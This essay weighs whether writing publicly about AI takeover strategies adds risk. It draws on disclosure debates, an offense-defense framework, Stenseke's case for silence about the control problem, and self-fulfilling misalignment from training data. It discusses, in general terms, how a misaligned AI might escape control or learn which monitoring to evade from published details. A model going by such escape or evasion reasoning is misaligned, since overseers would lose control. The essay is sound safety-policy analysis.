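Under the added-risk formula, an author has to sum the risk that publication adds through each kind of reader and compare the total with the risk it removes. The argument implies only that publication adds no risk through one kind of reader, a capable misaligned AI.

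### What publication could achieve

People are more likely to take a warning seriously if they can picture what it warns about. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls an AI investor who complained that people who predict doom never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen understood the frustration, but he thinks the vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve". The most direct way to show that AI could cause human extinction is to describe a concrete path to it, and every added detail makes that path easier to follow.

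Nielsen also describes a paradox that favours speaking up. A strong enough argument that something is dangerous tends to make people avoid it. If somebody had shown convincingly around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them.

An author can often make a takeover scenario believable without including much that an AI could use. Most people, for example, don't need instructions for opening a safe to believe that a skilled thief can do it.

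In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that silence would cripple humanity's response. That is hard to dispute for the general danger, since voters and governments can't respond to a danger that nobody mentions, but it doesn't show that they also need detailed takeover strategies. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gives a similar reason for writing scenarios. In *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling*, the group calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and expects any harm from it to be much smaller than the benefit of getting people to think about AI futures. The group may be right, but it doesn't measure the benefit.

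Openness could also bring more people to the problem. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* expresses doubt that a small, closed circle can solve any complex risk, and argues against betting the future on the judgement of a few researchers. A reader replied that posting such an argument in public is itself risky because of the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each release something, the least cautious decides for everyone. If five researchers have the same dangerous idea, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to post, the chance that at least one posts it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

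The reader recommended talking privately to people who are more worried, then checking how far opinions differ. The writer had already done so and remained unconvinced. The reader also pointed out that public debates about what is safe to discuss may lean towards openness, because the most worried people avoid them.

The most tangible benefit is that defenders can prepare in time. Microsoft researchers found in computer simulations that AI could redesign toxins so that companies that make DNA to order might not recognise them. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly on a fix for ten months and distributed it to these companies around the world before publishing its findings in *Science*. The team then restricted the more sensitive material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that scientists who want it must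 give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.

This team told the people who could fix the problem before telling everyone else. The researcher with the unposted strategy could do the same if she knew whom to tell. But her discovery concerns a whole type of institution, so she might have to warn thousands of organisations, and one of them would probably leak it.

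Defending against a published strategy also matters less if a proponent is right that many different strategies could lead to takeover. If an AI that lacks one strategy would find another as good, it would probably also find another when defenders block one. So an author can't dismiss the harm of publishing a strategy because the AI has many alternatives and also claim a large benefit from blocking it. Blocking it helps more against people and weaker AI systems, because they have fewer alternatives.

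### Kerckhoffs's principle

Yudkowsky and Soares think any safety plan that fails when people criticise it online is a bad plan. They joke that no ordinary water heater can hear people worrying about its safety and explode in response.

Cryptographers have a similar rule. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. In its modern form, the principle is that a cipher should be safe even if everything about it except the key is public. Designers who follow it publish their ciphers so that experts can attack them before anybody relies on them.

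The comparison works well as advice to AI developers. They should assume their systems will read every published takeover scenario, and they should not build a system that is safe only if it hasn't read them.

The argument works less well as advice to authors. Kerckhoffs told designers to build systems that stay secure even when attackers know the design, but it doesn't follow that publishing the weaknesses of a bad system is harmless. If a town has already fitted bad locks, a list of the houses that have them will still help burglars.

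Society also has no equivalent of a key. If an enemy learns the key to a cipher, the users can replace it in minutes and keep the rest of the system, but an institution with a publicly known weakness may have to retrain its staff or change the law. Experts can also try to break a new cipher for years before anyone uses it, whereas people already depend on the institutions that a takeover would exploit.

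### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when a publication gives more help to people who want to cause harm than to those who want to prevent it. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway, that defenders need to understand an attack, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University built and released a copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

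Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments suit software better than most other things. For attackers, the factors in their framework are whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and, if not, whether they could understand the publication and use it. For defenders, the factors are how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

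Software does well on the last two points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Locks do badly on both. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He admitted that no simple measure would fully prevent this except giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people expect disclosure.

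Social weaknesses can be harder still to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that nobody can patch or would want to. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing about AI research rather than takeover scenarios, and about much weaker AI, but their conclusion probably applies to the researcher's strategy because it also exploits a social system. An AI could now help an institution write new procedures in an afternoon, but persuading thousands of institutions to adopt them would still take time.

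The framework also implies that the readers who gain most from a publication are those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". It is the gap between the execution and devising thresholds, applied to people. The zone extends almost to the most capable people if only a few of the world's best scientists could make the discovery, and down to people with hardly any skill if the publication includes a program that anyone can run.

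They warn against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers, because it affects them least. The argument about misaligned AI is an extreme case of this, because it is about a single reader who may be more capable than any person.

An author might also say that somebody else will publish the idea soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each of ten researchers could excuse their own post by pointing to the other nine. The rule is sensible when publication by others is only a prediction, but less so once somebody has published the idea, because holding back then protects much less.

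If a takeover strategy is so obvious that any hostile reader would think of it, the people responsible for stopping it have probably thought of it too, and publishing it warns nobody. So an author who calls a strategy harmless because it is obvious also gives up much of the reason to publish it. The case for publishing is strongest when a superhuman AI would find the strategy but people would not. Defenders then learn something new from the post and the AI learns almost nothing, though every other reader learns something new as well.

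### Stenseke's case for silence

In *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2025) offers two arguments for not talking about the control problem, which is how to control a superintelligent AI whose goals or actions might conflict with human interests. The argument from counter-productivity is that a misaligned AI could use our efforts to solve the problem to undermine those efforts, unless we keep them secret. The argument from suspicion is that open discussion may make an AI more likely to see humanity as a threat and treat us as one.

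In the forum post *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, Stenseke recalls that he first had the idea about ten years earlier and thought it was silly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can.) When he returned to the idea, he found that hardly anyone had developed it.

A capable AI might work out many ways to escape human control, but it can't deduce which of them its developers are watching for. Even an efficient AI would have to learn that, and it could if a company published exactly how its monitoring works. An AI's ability to devise strategies is therefore not a good answer to the argument from counter-productivity.

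The argument from suspicion is weaker for a very capable AI. It could probably infer that people want to control it, since they monitor it and can switch it off. If it then learned that they had hidden their discussions, it might become more suspicious. A less capable system might be more influenced by what it reads, but this worry is mainly about its motives, not the means available to it.

Stenseke rejects the objections he considers to his two arguments for silence, but after considering objections to the policy itself, he finds it inconclusive whether people should adopt it. These findings are compatible because he claims only that each argument counts in favour of silence, and other considerations could outweigh both. He seems to have become more cautious as he worked on the idea. *First rule of the AI control problem* (2025), the Swedish university Chalmers' notice of a talk he gave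 that February, describes two arguments that "independently recommend" not talking. By July he was claiming only that they lend the policy some support.

He thinks the arguments probably extend to work on giving AI the right goals, though less directly. He also recommends topics that people can safely discuss whether or not they adopt the policy, so he isn't asking everyone to stop talking about AI.

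On the other hand, safety methods get less criticism when a company keeps them secret, so a misaligned AI might find a flaw before any outside researcher does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that researchers can't ethically test safety methods until they fail, because a failure might be a catastrophe for civilisation. It therefore calls for full transparency about methods, systematic attempts to break them, and very conservative conclusions.

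Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a compromise in which authors publish the method and keep the particulars secret. A bank can announce that it makes surprise inspections of its branches but keep the dates secret. Similarly, a developer could describe how it tests its models for deception but withhold the test questions, and replace them if they leak. This meets most of the need for outside criticism, while an AI still has to guess the details that would help it most.

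Secrecy can also keep information from people who should have it while failing to keep it from adversaries. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* recalls that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In that essay, Kokotajlo proposes that the public should know what the latest AI systems can do, and that outside scientists should be able to study them and criticise the case for their safety. He would still keep the model weights, the files needed to run them, from terrorists.

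### Changing the training data, not the conversation

If the worry is that models will learn from what people write, developers could change what the models read. This proposal comes from a debate about AI motives. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) suggested that text predicting hostile AI might help make AI hostile. Alex Turner, the safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, wanted AI companies to test for this effect and counteract it in training.

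Kokotajlo agreed with Turner's post but feared that people would use it to tell those who warn about AI to be quiet. He asked for a disclaimer, and wrote that "the point to intervene is in the AIs, not in the human discourse". Turner at first refused, calling a disclaimer too defensive, but then added a note that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would be too small to matter among trillions of words of training text. *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling* makes the same argument. It compares silence to getting into a self-driving car that chooses its destination from the sum of all human text, then begging people never to write about Death Valley.

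Martin Randall, who commented on Turner's post, found it hard to imagine a world in which writing about misaligned AI had been a mistake. If ordinary training text can't make an AI misaligned, the writing did no harm. If it can, people need to know so that they stop training on unfiltered text, and they can't find out without discussing it. The writing would be a mistake only if it were dangerous and the rest of the training text were safe. Even then, it has been too late to keep such writing out of the record since the release of *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

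The argument's last step doesn't apply to new strategies. Nobody can unpublish the idea of a hostile computer, but the researcher can still choose not to publish her strategy. Turner's point about trillions of words also applies better to general attitudes than to a strategy that appears nowhere else.

Filtering can hinder safety research. Raemon, another commenter, hopes to use a slightly superhuman AI to help make much more powerful systems safe, and doesn't see how it could do that without knowing how such systems go wrong. A developer could give the full material to one closely guarded model and withhold it from the rest, but that model would then have more information to misuse than the others.

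For an author, what developers will do matters more than what they should do. Turner conceded that if the effect is strong and developers ignore it in most future training runs, public discussion will have a downside. Filters also miss some material, and an agent can look up what they remove. A later commenter suggested that website owners try to block the programs that collect training text, but admitted that no method is foolproof.

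Even perfect filtering of training data would protect only against models. The dishonest official could still read the researcher's post online. Changing the training data is therefore a good alternative to staying silent about the general danger, since human readers mostly benefit from learning about it, but a poor alternative to withholding a strategy that people could use themselves.

### Outlines, mechanisms and recipes

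Authors can usually publish part of a strategy and withhold the rest. Suppose the researcher could describe hers at three levels of detail. A broad outline might be that an AI could gain power through institutions with weak oversight. A causal mechanism would explain why the oversight is weak. Perhaps two departments each assume that the other has checked a certain kind of request, so neither does. A usable recipe would list which requests to make, to whom, in what order and in what words.

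The table gives a rough judgement of how much each version would improve a reader's chance of success. The expert is someone with relevant skills or access who hasn't thought of the idea.

| Level of detail | Superhuman AI | Near-human-level system | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad outline | Not at all | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Causal mechanism | Little or not at all | Possibly a lot | A lot | A little |
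| Usable recipe | Little or not at all | A lot | Slightly more than the mechanism | Possibly a lot |

The superhuman AI might still gain a little from the two detailed versions, because they could contain facts it can't deduce. The expert gains most from the mechanism and could write most of the recipe from it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that published AI research code matters most to less capable people, since the most capable could recreate it from the paper. A recipe helps a novice more with sending letters than with laboratory work, which takes practice.

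The public can understand the danger from the outline, but defenders usually need the mechanism, because they can't fix a weakness without knowing its cause. A recipe might help them test a fix, but the researcher can send it to them privately, much as Microsoft's team gave its sensitive material only to people it had vetted.

Some invented numbers show how the best choice can lie between publishing nothing and publishing everything. They exclude the superhuman AI, assuming the argument is right about it. Suppose that if the researcher says nothing, there is a 10% chance that somebody gets the idea and tries it, and an 80% chance that the weakness is still there when they do. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If she publishes the mechanism, more people may try the attack, but defenders are more likely to have fixed the weakness.

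| What she publishes | Chance that somebody tries | Chance that the weakness remains | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Mechanism | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Mechanism and recipe | 40% | 35% | 14% |

With these numbers, she should publish the mechanism and leave out the recipe. If the institutions were slow to fix the weakness, so that it had a 70% chance of remaining after she published the mechanism, the risk would be 10.5%, and she would do better to warn the institutions privately or say nothing.

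An author can accept the argument and still omit a recipe from her paper, because the argument covers only the superhuman column of the first table. Even if she believes a superintelligence would find the recipe in a second, she can leave it out because the dishonest official or an AI that is not yet superhuman could use it.

Nielsen holds almost exactly this combination of views. He thinks it very likely that a superintelligence could find simple, cheap technologies capable of ending humanity, which he calls "recipes for ruin". Yet *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the published text of a talk about such risks, leaves out a section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics. The material was already public and had made the talk more concrete, but he saw no good reason to collect it in one place. He expected critics to call the text too vague without the section, and thought they would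 have called it irresponsible with the section included, but he still considered omission the better choice.

How an author mentions an omission matters too. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said one method of building a nuclear weapon was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". After the remark appeared in a book by John McPhee, it prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. Taylor had withheld the method but revealed that a simple one existed. The two people still lacked the nuclear material, which governments control fairly well. The researcher's strategy may need nothing so scarce, so if she leaves out the method, she should also avoid saying how easy it is.
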